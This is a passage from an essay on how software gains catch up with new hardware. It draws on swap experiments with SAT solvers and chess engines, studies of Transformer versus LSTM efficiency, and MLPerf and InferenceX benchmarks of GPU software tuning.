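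That is 18 times less arithmetic than using every parameter, whereas the 2:4 pattern reduces arithmetic by at most a factor of two. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of mixture-of-experts models, because a conventional model of equal quality would need fewer than 671 billion parameters. The gap is still large, and several features of the design help explain why mixture-of-experts models spread.

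Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model is an ordinary dense matrix, so it runs on kernels that engineers have tuned for years. The GPU skips whole blocks of weights instead of selecting weights within groups of four, so it needs no position bits. The choice of experts depends on the token, so a weight skipped for one token can still be used for another, whereas pruning removes it permanently. The model also trains with the router from the start, so developers save arithmetic during training and don't have to recover lost accuracy afterwards.

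Mixture-of-experts models mainly create extra work for engineers. All the experts must be in memory even though each token uses only a few, so a large model needs many GPUs, and each token must be sent to the GPUs that hold its experts. If the router favours a few experts, some GPUs sit idle while others finish. Companies training frontier models already employ people who solve such problems, but most people who download a model and want it to run faster do not.

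### Why some features caught on

Across these cases, loss of accuracy seems to have mattered most. Low-precision arithmetic also reduced accuracy, but researchers found fixes that worked for most networks, and library writers built them in so that users only had to change a setting. No such fix exists yet for 2:4 sparsity on large models. Each new model needs its own long retraining run, which someone has to fund before anyone sees a speedup. For TPUs, the obstacle was the work of moving programs from one framework to another, not accuracy.

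The advertised speedup was a poor guide to the actual one in every case, but users accepted a shortfall when the remaining gain was large and easy to get. When 2x is promised, a 1.4x speedup is still worth changing a number format for, but 1.2x usually doesn't justify retraining a model. The next chip also often halved precision again, which offered a larger gain.

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind researchers writing on the blog of the computer architecture society SIGARCH, argue that unusual methods are neglected because chips don't support them, and that chips don't support them because nobody uses them. Sparse tensor cores don't fit that argument well, since the support came first and the users didn't follow. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also observe that researchers get the most from today's chips by recasting a problem as a series of matrix multiplications. This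 fits sparsity better, since mixture-of-experts models do just that. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) are similarly trying to make scattered sparsity practical, with a new storage format and kernels that fit the ordinary pipelines of current GPUs, for both training and running models.

Hardware support for mixture-of-experts models came after the software. NVIDIA gave Rubin a lower-overhead way to fetch weights that share a layout but lie in different parts of memory, because locating and moving expert weights takes so much time in models with many experts.

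## Experiments that pair old software with new hardware, and the reverse

A swap experiment separates the gains due to software from those due to hardware. The experimenter runs an old and a new program for the same task on both an old and a new machine, testing all four combinations. Case histories can show when software came to make full use of a chip, but they rarely show how much of a gain came from each, because people usually changed both at once.

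| | Old hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | A: what people had | C: what a faster machine gives an unchanged program |
| New software | B: what the old machine could have done | D: what people have now |

B minus A is the gain from software on the old machine, which is hardware overhang in Gwern's sense. D minus C is the gain from software on the new machine. If software and hardware contribute independently, the two differences are equal. For example, if A is 10, B is 20 and C is 30, independent gains would make D 40. If D is 100 instead, the other 60 points come from combining the new program with the new machine. This interaction is the part of the design most relevant to lags.

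### Twenty years of SAT solvers

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. For example, setting y to true satisfies "(x or y) and (not x or y)". Early solvers guessed a value, followed its consequences and backed up when they hit a contradiction. Since the late 1990s, most solvers have also identified which guesses caused the contradiction and recorded a rule against repeating them, a method called clause learning.

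In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran old and new solvers on a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III and on a 2019 server with Intel Xeon processors of up to 3 GHz. They used 200 problems drawn from competitions in 2009 and 2012. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory per problem on both machines, so the server's extra memory gave it no advantage. The main contest was between three old solvers (Grasp, zChaff and siege) and three new ones (Glucose, CaDiCaL and MapleSat19), but the researchers also tested several others.

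| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 PC | Solved on the 2019 server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | 84 | 178 |
| Lingeling | 2013 | 87 | 186 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

With the best solver chosen for each combination, old software solved 73 problems on the old machine and 93 on the new one, while new software solved 106 and 195. New software on old hardware therefore narrowly beat old software on new hardware. The two pairings tie at 124 if a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers solved it.

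The old software on the old hardware solved 73 problems, and the new software on the new hardware solved 195, a gain of 122. New software alone would have added 33 and new hardware alone 20, so the remaining 69 needed both. The better software therefore added 102 problems on the new machine, compared with 33 on the old one.

The choice of problems accounts for part of this. Fichte and colleagues wanted problems that modern solvers could mostly solve, but not easily. On another modern machine, Glucose averaged 86 seconds for each problem it solved. If the 1999 PC is about ten times slower, a problem that takes 86 seconds on the modern machine would take around 14 minutes on the PC, just under the time limit, and harder ones would time out. Many of the problems were so far out of reach for the oldest solvers that a faster machine hardly helped, and Grasp solved only three more on hardware twenty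 years newer.

Newer solvers may also be tuned to newer machines. MapleSat19 won a major solver competition in 2019 and did best on the 2019 server, but on the 1999 PC it solved 29 fewer problems than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but they suspected its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and strong tuning for modern hardware. Slow memory access on modern processors also favours solvers that do extra arithmetic to simplify the formula as they go.

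The computer scientist Donald Knuth's solvers help separate these explanations, because he wrote them all in the same style, without tricks for particular machines. His simplest solver, which does not learn clauses, solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one. His clause-learning solver solved 31 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. The interaction is again 69 problems, and tuning to hardware cannot be the cause. When Knuth's preprocessor simplified the formulas first, the interaction shrank to 32, which is still large. A better algorithm can evidently gain more from a faster machine even if it was not written with that machine in mind.

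The 2019 server had several cores, but the researchers tested only solvers that run on one, so the results understate what the server could do. They also compiled and ran the old solvers with modern system software, which makes those solvers look better. But the comparison leaves out some good old solvers. BerkMin, a successful solver of the early 2000s, survives as a binary that would not run on any recent version of Linux, and the source code of siege seems to be lost.

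In the table, MiniSat from 2008 solved 178 problems on the 2019 server, 91% of the best score. So software that could use one of that server's cores well existed eleven years before the server. The problems may favour MiniSat's generation somewhat, because they come from competitions held soon after it appeared. Still, if the lag ends when software reaches nine-tenths of the best known performance, the lag was negative here, as it was for the 2006 map-reduce programs that Chu and colleagues tested on a simulated 64-core chip.

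Optimisation software allows a similar comparison of speed. Linear programming finds the best mix of quantities within limits on their weighted sums, and mixed-integer programming adds the requirement that some quantities be whole numbers. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, estimated that hardware became about 20 times faster over the two decades. Algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones, for combined speedups of about 180 and 1,000 times. Individual speedups varied very widely around these averages. The averages also understate the progress in software, because the old solvers could not finish many problems that solvers now can, and no speedup can be calculated for those problems.

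### Chess on slower and slower machines

Chess suits swap experiments because Elo ratings put all players on one scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was then rated around 2,860. LessWrong contributor hippke tested whether better software would have made the supercomputer unnecessary.

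*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) describes an experiment with Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine rated 3,302 when it examined about 17.5 million positions per move. Instead of using old computers, hippke made the engine play a copy of itself that had half as much time, recorded how many points the copy lost, and repeated this twelve times.

| Halvings of computing power | Positions examined per move | Rating |
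|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 4 | 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 6 | 273,000 | 3,030 |
| 8 | 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 12 | 4,300 | 1,903 |

The first four halvings of the number of positions Stockfish 8 searched lowered its rating by 97 points, and the last four lowered it by 899. To convert positions into years, hippke looked up how fast Stockfish 8 runs on old processors and concluded that it would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1997 PC. The engines people had on their PCs reached that level around 2006, so the overhang was about nine years.

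The 1997 date replaced the 1994 date from hippke's first attempt, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), which relied on a general measure of processor speed. The newer date is also approximate, since hippke allows that the speeds matched to each year could be off by a factor of a few. In the table, a rating of 2,860 requires roughly 90,000 positions per move, or about 4,000 per second at the pace of the reference games. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 managed 6,200 per second, so 1997 may be a year or two late.

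The ratings probably understate Stockfish's strength on slow machines as well. In hippke's later tests, games between versions of the same engine exaggerated rating differences. If that also holds for handicapped copies, Stockfish 8 lost fewer points with each halving than the table shows. A programmer who adapted it to a 1990s processor might also have made it a few times faster.

### How much is adaptation to bigger computers?

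In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a fuller version of this experiment. He wanted to know how easily people improve algorithms. Chess records show that new engines need less computing power than old ones to reach a given level of play, but the saving depends on the level, because developers design new engines to play well on new machines. He therefore divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

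His proposal measures the third part with two matches. The first runs the old engine on its native hardware and measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. The second runs the new engine on its native hardware and measures how much computing power the old engine needs to catch up. If the new engine wins the first match with 1% of the old machine's power, software improved by a factor of 100 at the old engine's own task. If the old engine needs 10,000 times the new machine's power in the second, software improved by a factor of 10,000 at the new engine's task, and the extra factor of 100 is adaptation.

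The Stockfish 8 experiment addresses the first match. The second was harder to run. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke set Rebel 6, one of the stronger engines of the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on equal terms. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which shows that it is stronger but not by how much. From the engines' published ratings, hippke calculated that Rebel should draw about one game in 2,200.

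In a narrower experiment, the chess engine Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, the best affordable desktop processors became about eight times faster at running the program. With eight times the power, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. That is about 50% of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a list that rates many engines, and about 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's tests against itself, so hippke credited computing power with 30% to 50% of the progress.

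This probably gives hardware too much credit. The 32-fold figure is the gap between the engines at equal computing power, so the hardware gain comes on top of the 379 points. Hardware would then account for 189 of 568 points, or a third. Counting in doublings gives a similar split, with three from hardware and five from software. hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, and the split may differ in longer ones.

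These tests don't measure Christiano's third part, because none of them slowed Stockfish 13 down until it only matched Stockfish 3 on a 2013 machine. Some evidence suggests this part is substantial. Stockfish uses many cores better than its rivals do. Since 2020 it has judged positions with a small neural network, which, according to one reply to Christiano, needs more memory than a 1997 PC had. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a larger neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a slow machine.

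### Why estimates of hardware's share disagree

Estimates of hardware's share of progress in chess, based on historical records, vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) put it at about half, using very noisy estimates. Across all six areas, which included SAT solving and factoring large numbers, gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found a much higher share for computing power. Among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, it explained 88% of the variation in Elo ratings, and a tenfold increase went with 242 more Elo points. In the other four areas they studied (Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration), the share was between 49% and 94%.

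The gap between 88% and a third comes largely from the method. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average, while the computing power they used grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that growth is worth about 34 points, which would leave only about 4 for software. But the 242 points probably include the effect of better programs, because software improved over the same decades and a comparison across years attributes to hardware any software gain that arrived in step with it. Some of those programs existed only because machines had become fast enough for them, and a percentage split can't clearly assign such gains to either hardware or software. Swap experiments at least show how large these gains are.

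### Transformers against LSTMs

Language-model researchers use the same experimental design but vary the amount of training computation instead of the machine. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained old and new kinds of model with small and moderately larger amounts of computation. They wanted to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

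The first experiments were ablations, in which a researcher replaces one part of a system and measures how much worse it performs. Gundlach and colleagues took a small, 3.6-million-parameter version of the modern Transformer, the attention-based design that has dominated language modelling since its invention in 2017. They put back one older component at a time and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token.

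| Newer component | Older component | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Normalisation before each layer | After each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Any of three learning-rate schedules | One another | under 1.05× |

These savings do not multiply together. Going by the separate ablations, a Transformer with four old components should have needed 3.55 times as much computation as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The researchers think an old component fits badly with newer ones, so it does more harm among them than among others from its own time. Old programs on new machines may likewise do badly because of the mismatch rather than their age.

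The most important comparison was between the modern Transformer and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. At the loss used in the ablations, the Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient. Including outside estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total gain was about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

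Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at many sizes and found that the gap widened. At a lower loss, which takes more computation to reach, the Transformer was 29 times more efficient. For each design they fitted a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the number of operations in training, A is a constant and 1.9 is the estimated loss of a perfect model. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as computation grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the old-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

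The small difference between these exponents matters when C grows by factors of thousands. To match an old-style Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs a number of operations proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.33, about tenfold for every thousandfold increase in C.

At 2017 training budgets, the fitted curves give the Transformer an advantage of about 77 times over the LSTM. Budgets then grew by about 4.1 times a year, or 4,700 times by 2023, which raises the advantage about 16-fold, to roughly 1,200. Gundlach and colleagues report 1,309, the product of two factors. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers as developers first trained them accounts for a factor of 352. The other factor, 3.7, comes from correcting how developers divided a budget between model size and training data.

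This correction replaced the advice of a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI. With a hundred times more computation, their formula would make a model about 29 times larger and its training data only about 3.5 times larger. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each. The two formulas gave similar results at the scale Kaplan's team had studied but diverged at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the correction but did not test it experimentally, and it is unclear which developers followed the 2020 advice.

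Everything else in the reconstruction contributes a factor of 2.6, which includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs. Multiplying this by 352 for the Transformer and 3.7 for the data correction gives a total gain of about 3,360 from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the data correction for 16%, or 88% together.

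### How far the small models can be trusted

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. The calculation's 2023 compute budget, 1.3 × 10²² operations, is more than ten thousand times larger than that of any model the team trained. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found the general idea persuasive but described an earlier version of the study, which projected even further, as "heroically extrapolating" by five orders of magnitude.

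Small errors in the exponents grow over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total after making the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% larger or smaller. With the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. With the constant A fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. In both cases the two big changes still made up most of the total. So the claim that a few changes dominate is considerably more reliable than the figure of 3,360, and 352 is best read as "probably hundreds".

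The 2017 figure of 77 comes from a shorter extrapolation, and other estimates are fairly close to it. Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's gain at 60, and another group put it at 20 to 50 for about 10¹⁹ operations.

The comparison may also understate what LSTMs can do. Thousands of researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers, while very little has been published on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned both with equal care, but better settings for a large LSTM might exist, and they would shrink the gap. The comparisons of SAT solvers and chess engines have the same problem, since nobody kept improving the old programs after better ones replaced them.

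Counting operations also leaves out much of what happens during a hardware-software lag. Kernels such as FlashAttention save time without changing the number of operations, so the count doesn't include their gains. During training, a Transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits a GPU much better than an LSTM's token-by-token processing. Measured in days on real chips, the Transformer's advantage should be larger than these figures suggest.

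### Scale-dependent algorithms

The Transformer is a scale-dependent algorithm, meaning that its advantage grows with the amount of compute used. A scale-independent improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so a small experiment is enough to measure it. The modern activation functions and normalisation methods seem to be scale-independent, since the exponents for old-style and modern Transformers were almost the same.

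Like the Transformer, mixture-of-experts designs may bring gains that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated the saving from these designs as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7 times at 10²² operations and the other of 20 times at 10²⁰, and in both the gain kept growing with scale. The two estimates differ, but if the gain does grow with scale, the 88% is too low. Some methods become less useful as scale grows, and Forethought also cites evidence that filtering training data helps small models but eventually harms large ones.

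When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, a single invention can look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then change only their budget. If the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025, the usual measurement method shows algorithms improving steadily by more than a third each year, even though they haven't changed since 2018. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. For a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, Gundlach and colleagues calculate annual progress of about 63% relative to LSTMs and none relative to ordinary Transformers.

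The same essay discusses nanochat, a recent program that spends $73 to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2. Training the original cost about $43,000 in 2019. The essay divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning for the hardware and 8 from better data. That split is an informed guess, because the comparison covers only old software on old hardware and new software on new hardware. Testing old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware would show how much each contributed.

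Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested a complete grid of two kinds of software, pairing each of seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with each of seven sets of training text from the same years. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, unlike those from solvers and machines in the SAT experiment.

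Patel and Han argue against reading this as proof that recipes matter little. They think better recipes helped mainly by making larger amounts of computation usable, because they kept long training runs stable and fit bigger models into memory. An experiment with a small fixed budget cannot detect that effect. This is a serious limitation for studying lags, because software of that kind is what makes it possible to train better models on a new generation of chips.

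### Unused potential is not a date

Running Stockfish 8 on a 1997 PC shows what the hardware could do with later software, but not how soon anyone could have written that software. The nine-year gap compares this hypothetical result with the actual history of PC engines, which had faster machines by 2006. The hardware-software lag is instead the time from the 1997 PC to the first program that could play at Kasparov's level on it. Stockfish 8 appeared in 2016, so this lag was at most about 19 years. An earlier engine may well have reached that level on the same PC, but checking would require running each year's best engine at the speed of a 1997 machine.

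The SAT results come closest to that kind of test. On the 1999 PC, the best score was 73 with software from 1996, 84 with software from 2008 and 106 with software from 2016. Developers were still finding unused capacity in the machine 17 years after it was built, without trying to. Because they write for the computers their users have, the figures for new software on old hardware probably understate what a determined programmer could achieve today.

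Experiments that run new software on old hardware also overstate what programmers could have achieved at the time, because part of the software's advantage comes from having been developed on newer hardware. Stockfish's developers test a change by playing thousands of fast games. With Stockfish 8, a good desktop processor from 2021 examines about 71 million positions per second and a Pentium III from 1999 examines 127,000, so a test that takes a day on the newer processor would take about a year and a half on the older one. Developers in the 1990s could have used shallower searches or more machines, but they could not have tried nearly as many ideas.

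When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, more computing power makes it easier to notice as well as more useful, so the date of its discovery depends partly on the hardware. Experiments that run newer software at older compute budgets also remove that dependence. The Transformer is an example. At the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, a typical notable model of 2012 had a budget of a few times 10¹⁵ operations. At about that scale, their modern Transformer was only around eight times more efficient than an LSTM, and much of that advantage came from components invented after 2017. Someone who had tried an early version in 2012 might have seen a modest gain and attributed it to tuning. Forethought argues that by 2026 even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it.

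## Software gains on the same chip after release

One way to measure software gains is to time a task soon after a chip ships, then time it again on the same chip months later with newer software. The hardware has not changed, so the difference comes from software. This is simpler than a swap experiment because nobody has to get old programs running again. Published gains measured this way range from 1.3 times to 110 times, and most of the largest are on chips whose first results were very poor.

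### MLPerf

The longest series of results comes from MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a fixed quality. MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system answers requests with a trained model, either with all the requests available at once (the offline scenario) or with requests arriving at random and a deadline for each answer (the server scenario). Companies submit their own results, usually twice a year for each test. NVIDIA has published most of the comparisons that hold the chip and the task fixed.

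| Chip | Task | First result | Later result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Training, best case | July 2020 | November 2022 | 2.5× |
| H100 | Training GPT-3 on 512 chips | June 2023 | June 2024 | 1.27× |
| H100 | Object detection | September 2022 | April 2023 | 1.54× |
| H100 | GPT-J language model, server | September 2023 | March 2024 | almost 3× |
| GB300 | DeepSeek-R1 language model, server | September 2025 | April 2026 | up to 2.77× |

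The GB300 is a later Blackwell GPU with more memory. NVIDIA tested it in the GB300 NVL72, a rack-scale system that joins 72 of these GPUs with fast links. *Nvidia's MLPerf Gains Show Software Still Matters* notes that the GB300 figure is NVIDIA's own. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* credits the improvement to two NVIDIA programs, TensorRT-LLM and Dynamo, and adds that partner companies' submissions confirmed the improvement.

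The largest gains went to language-model inference, where the software was youngest. DeepSeek-R1 and the GB300 entered MLPerf in the same round, so NVIDIA's first result came from a new chip running a new task. NVIDIA had been tuning its code for training GPT-3-like models for years before the H100 arrived, which left less room for improvement.

These figures need some discounting, because most are "up to" figures taken from the task that improved most. Submitters also know the tests months in advance and tune for those exact models, so MLPerf results reflect what a chip maker's own engineers can do rather than what a typical customer gets. The tasks also change between rounds. For example, the 2026 inference round added MLPerf's first text-to-video model and replaced its recommendation model. Each replacement ends a series of comparable results, so few series follow a chip for more than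 two or three years.

### InferenceMAX and InferenceX

In October 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis started a benchmark that continuously tests NVIDIA and AMD chips with open-source software and publishes the settings. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX*, expected new hardware to bring a jump in performance each year and software to add continuous gains. SemiAnalysis had renamed the benchmark InferenceX by February 2026, when Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) described its second version in *InferenceX v2*.

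The benchmark reports two speeds. Throughput is the number of tokens a GPU produces per second across all users, and interactivity is the number each user receives per second. Serving more users at once raises throughput but lowers interactivity. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200. A chip's performance is therefore a curve, and the size of a software gain depends on the point on the curve at which it is measured.

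SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* page lists several results for single chips. The biggest is for AMD's MI355X, a rival to Blackwell that went on sale in 2025.

| Chip | Model | Period | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | DeepSeek-R1 | One update of the serving software | Up to 1.8× |
| B200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 weeks | About 1.7× (per megawatt) |
| B300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Under a week | 3× |
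| MI355X | Kimi K2.5 | 25 days | 7.7× |
| MI355X | Qwen3.5 | 3 months | Up to 19× |
| MI355X | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 days | 110× |

The summary of the 19-fold gain also reports a smaller, 4.9-fold gain in the MI355X's peak throughput, from about 1,300 tokens per second in February 2026 to 6,400 in May.

### A hundredfold in 26 days

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 24 April 2026. It ran on NVIDIA's newer chips that day, but on AMD's MI355X each user got at most 2.4 tokens per second, slower than most people read. AMD's engineers and other contributors then made 31 performance changes to SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026) reports a large headline gain from these changes, but its tables also support much smaller ones.

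| Comparison | Before | After (21 May) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result with 8 simultaneous requests against the best later result | 20.4 | 2,256 | 110× |
| Best result on 25 April against the best later result | 67.4 | 2,256 | 33× |
| Throughput at 10 tokens per second per user, since 2 May | 169 | 2,162 | 12.8× |
| Best result on 2 May against the best later result | 500 | 2,256 | 4.5× |

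The first two rows include a switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, which AMD's software could not handle for this model on the first day. The last two rows use 4-bit numbers throughout. The figure of 12.8 is probably the fairest for someone running a service, because users notice how fast their own responses arrive.

*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) attributes almost all of V4 Pro's performance gain on AMD's MI355X to replacing generic PyTorch code with kernels written for the chip. The MI355X had been on sale for most of a year, but many of those kernels did not exist for any AMD chip because V4 Pro has an unusual attention design. Much of the software work behind a lag can therefore start again with each new kind of model, even on a chip that engineers already know well.

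By late May the improved kernels were still mostly in a side branch of SGLang, and SemiAnalysis expected users of the main version to get roughly a tenth of the measured speed. In terms of the four clocks, the demonstration took under a month, but there was still no mature library.

The MI355X also remained about five times slower than NVIDIA's B200 at 15 to 30 tokens per second per user. On paper it has 12% more peak throughput than the B200, the same memory bandwidth and 60% more memory. Its links between GPUs are slower, but SemiAnalysis judged that a minor factor and blamed software for nearly the whole gap. It thought AMD could realistically catch up within a couple of weeks. In a newer test in August, AMD matched the B200 on performance per dollar for the time to a complete answer, until further work on vLLM changed the comparison again. On Qwen3.5, another model tested that summer,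 SemiAnalysis found a 20-fold gap between the MI355X and the GB300 rack.

### Fitting a maturity curve

A simple model of this process is

P(t) = Pmax (1 − e^(−t/T))

where P(t) is the performance after t days, Pmax is the ceiling that software will eventually reach, and T sets the pace. The curve closes 63% of the gap to the ceiling after T days, 86% after 2T and 95% after 3T. It assumes that engineers find the big gains first.

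The MI355X series has five dates, counted from the release of V4 Pro. A least-squares fit with both Pmax and T free gives no finite answer, because a straight line rising by about 83 tokens per second per day fits better than any curve that levels off. The series had not begun to flatten after 27 days, so estimating T requires assuming a ceiling. A reasonable guess is about 3,500 tokens per second, the B200's peak with the same software and number format, which gives a T of about 32 days. A ceiling of 5,000 gives about 50 days.

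| Days since release | Measured | Ceiling 3,500, T = 32 | Ceiling 5,000, T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 108 | 99 |
| 8 | 500 | 774 | 739 |
| 10 | 615 | 939 | 906 |
| 16 | 1,503 | 1,377 | 1,369 |
| 27 | 2,256 | 1,995 | 2,086 |

On these figures, the software would reach 90% of its ceiling after 2.3T, or roughly two and a half to four months. Both curves are too high in the second week and too low afterwards. Actual progress started slowly because engineers first had to get every operation running on the chip, and it sped up once they had removed the worst bottlenecks. An S-shaped curve would fit better, but five points are too few to estimate one reliably.

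T also depends on how many people do the work. Four main contributors wrote most of the 31 changes, and a larger team might have halved T. The formula also does not suit the B200, whose curve would have to start well above zero because it served V4 Pro on the first day at about 60% of the rate it reached six weeks later.

### Software, memory or system design

On 18 November 2026, Li of the research group Epoch AI reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents) had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The increase in 8-bit capacity does not account for the remaining factor of about 1.8 (4.6/2.6).

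Software tuning probably accounts for little of that 1.8. Li combined chip sales with an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) that adds memory and communication between chips to arithmetic speed. Memory and communication depend mostly on the hardware, and buyers were moving to chips with more of both.

InferenceX's comparisons within one generation support this reading. The GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell GPUs, while a B200 server joins eight. On DeepSeek-R1, it delivered up to 4.4 times the B200's throughput per GPU at 125 tokens per second per user, because it could spread the model's experts over 32 GPUs without using slower links. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 and costs about 20% more to run, but its performance per dollar on V4 Pro was 2.31 times higher in the middle of the curve. It also has faster 4-bit arithmetic, so memory may not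 explain the whole gain. Both gains are larger than the 1.7-fold gain from six weeks of software work on the B200.

Memory can also determine whether a model runs properly. NVIDIA advertises that the GB300 rack handles up to 15 times as much agentic work per megawatt as an H200 server on V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much on the larger Kimi K3. The machines are the same in both comparisons, so the fivefold difference comes from the model. SemiAnalysis found that chips of the H200's generation struggled to serve Kimi K3 at all.

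Still, these gains also depend on software that uses the hardware well. As with the SAT solvers, part of the gain can't be credited to either one alone. Early software for V4 Pro on the GB300 spread the experts over only eight GPUs, as if the rack were a set of ordinary servers. Most of the improvement between early May and early June came from spreading them over 16 GPUs and assigning more GPUs to processing prompts.

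Better software can sometimes substitute for better system design. A GPU normally runs thousands of separate kernels for each token, and starting and stopping them takes time. TileRT, a program that SemiAnalysis tested in August 2026, compiles the whole text-generation stage into one kernel that runs continuously. On eight B200s, it generated 340 tokens per second for a single user of GLM-5, 1.9 times the best result from a GB300 rack. But it served only one request at a time, and its total throughput per GPU was about a third lower than the rack's. The 340 tokens per second was still only about 22% of what the B200s' memory bandwidth would allow with 8-bit numbers, about twenty months after the chip reached customers.

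### One kernel, four versions

Attention is an example of tuning within a single operation. For a text of N tokens, the kernel computes an N × N table of scores, one for each pair of tokens. It applies softmax to turn each row into weights that add up to 1, then uses the weights to average the tokens' values. Older kernels wrote the whole table to the GPU's main memory and read it back. With 32,768 tokens and 16-bit numbers, the table takes about 2 GB for each attention head, and a model has many heads.

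The first FlashAttention, from 2022, never stores the table and instead computes it in small tiles that fit in on-chip memory. Softmax makes this difficult because it divides e^s for each score s by the sum of e^s over the whole row, and a tile holds only part of a row. The kernel therefore keeps a running maximum m and a running sum of e^(s−m), because subtracting the maximum keeps the numbers from overflowing. If a row's first tile holds scores of 1 and 3, m is 3 and the sum is e^(−2) + 1, or 1.135. If the next tile holds a 4, the kernel multiplies the old sum by e^(3−4) and adds 1, which gives 1.418, exactly the result of processing the whole row at once. The kernel does slightly more arithmetic than before but moves far less data.

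FlashAttention still reached only 25% to 40% of an A100's peak throughput. FlashAttention-2, released in July 2023, raised that share to between 50% and 73% by dividing the work among the chip's cores differently and cutting the arithmetic outside matrix multiplication.

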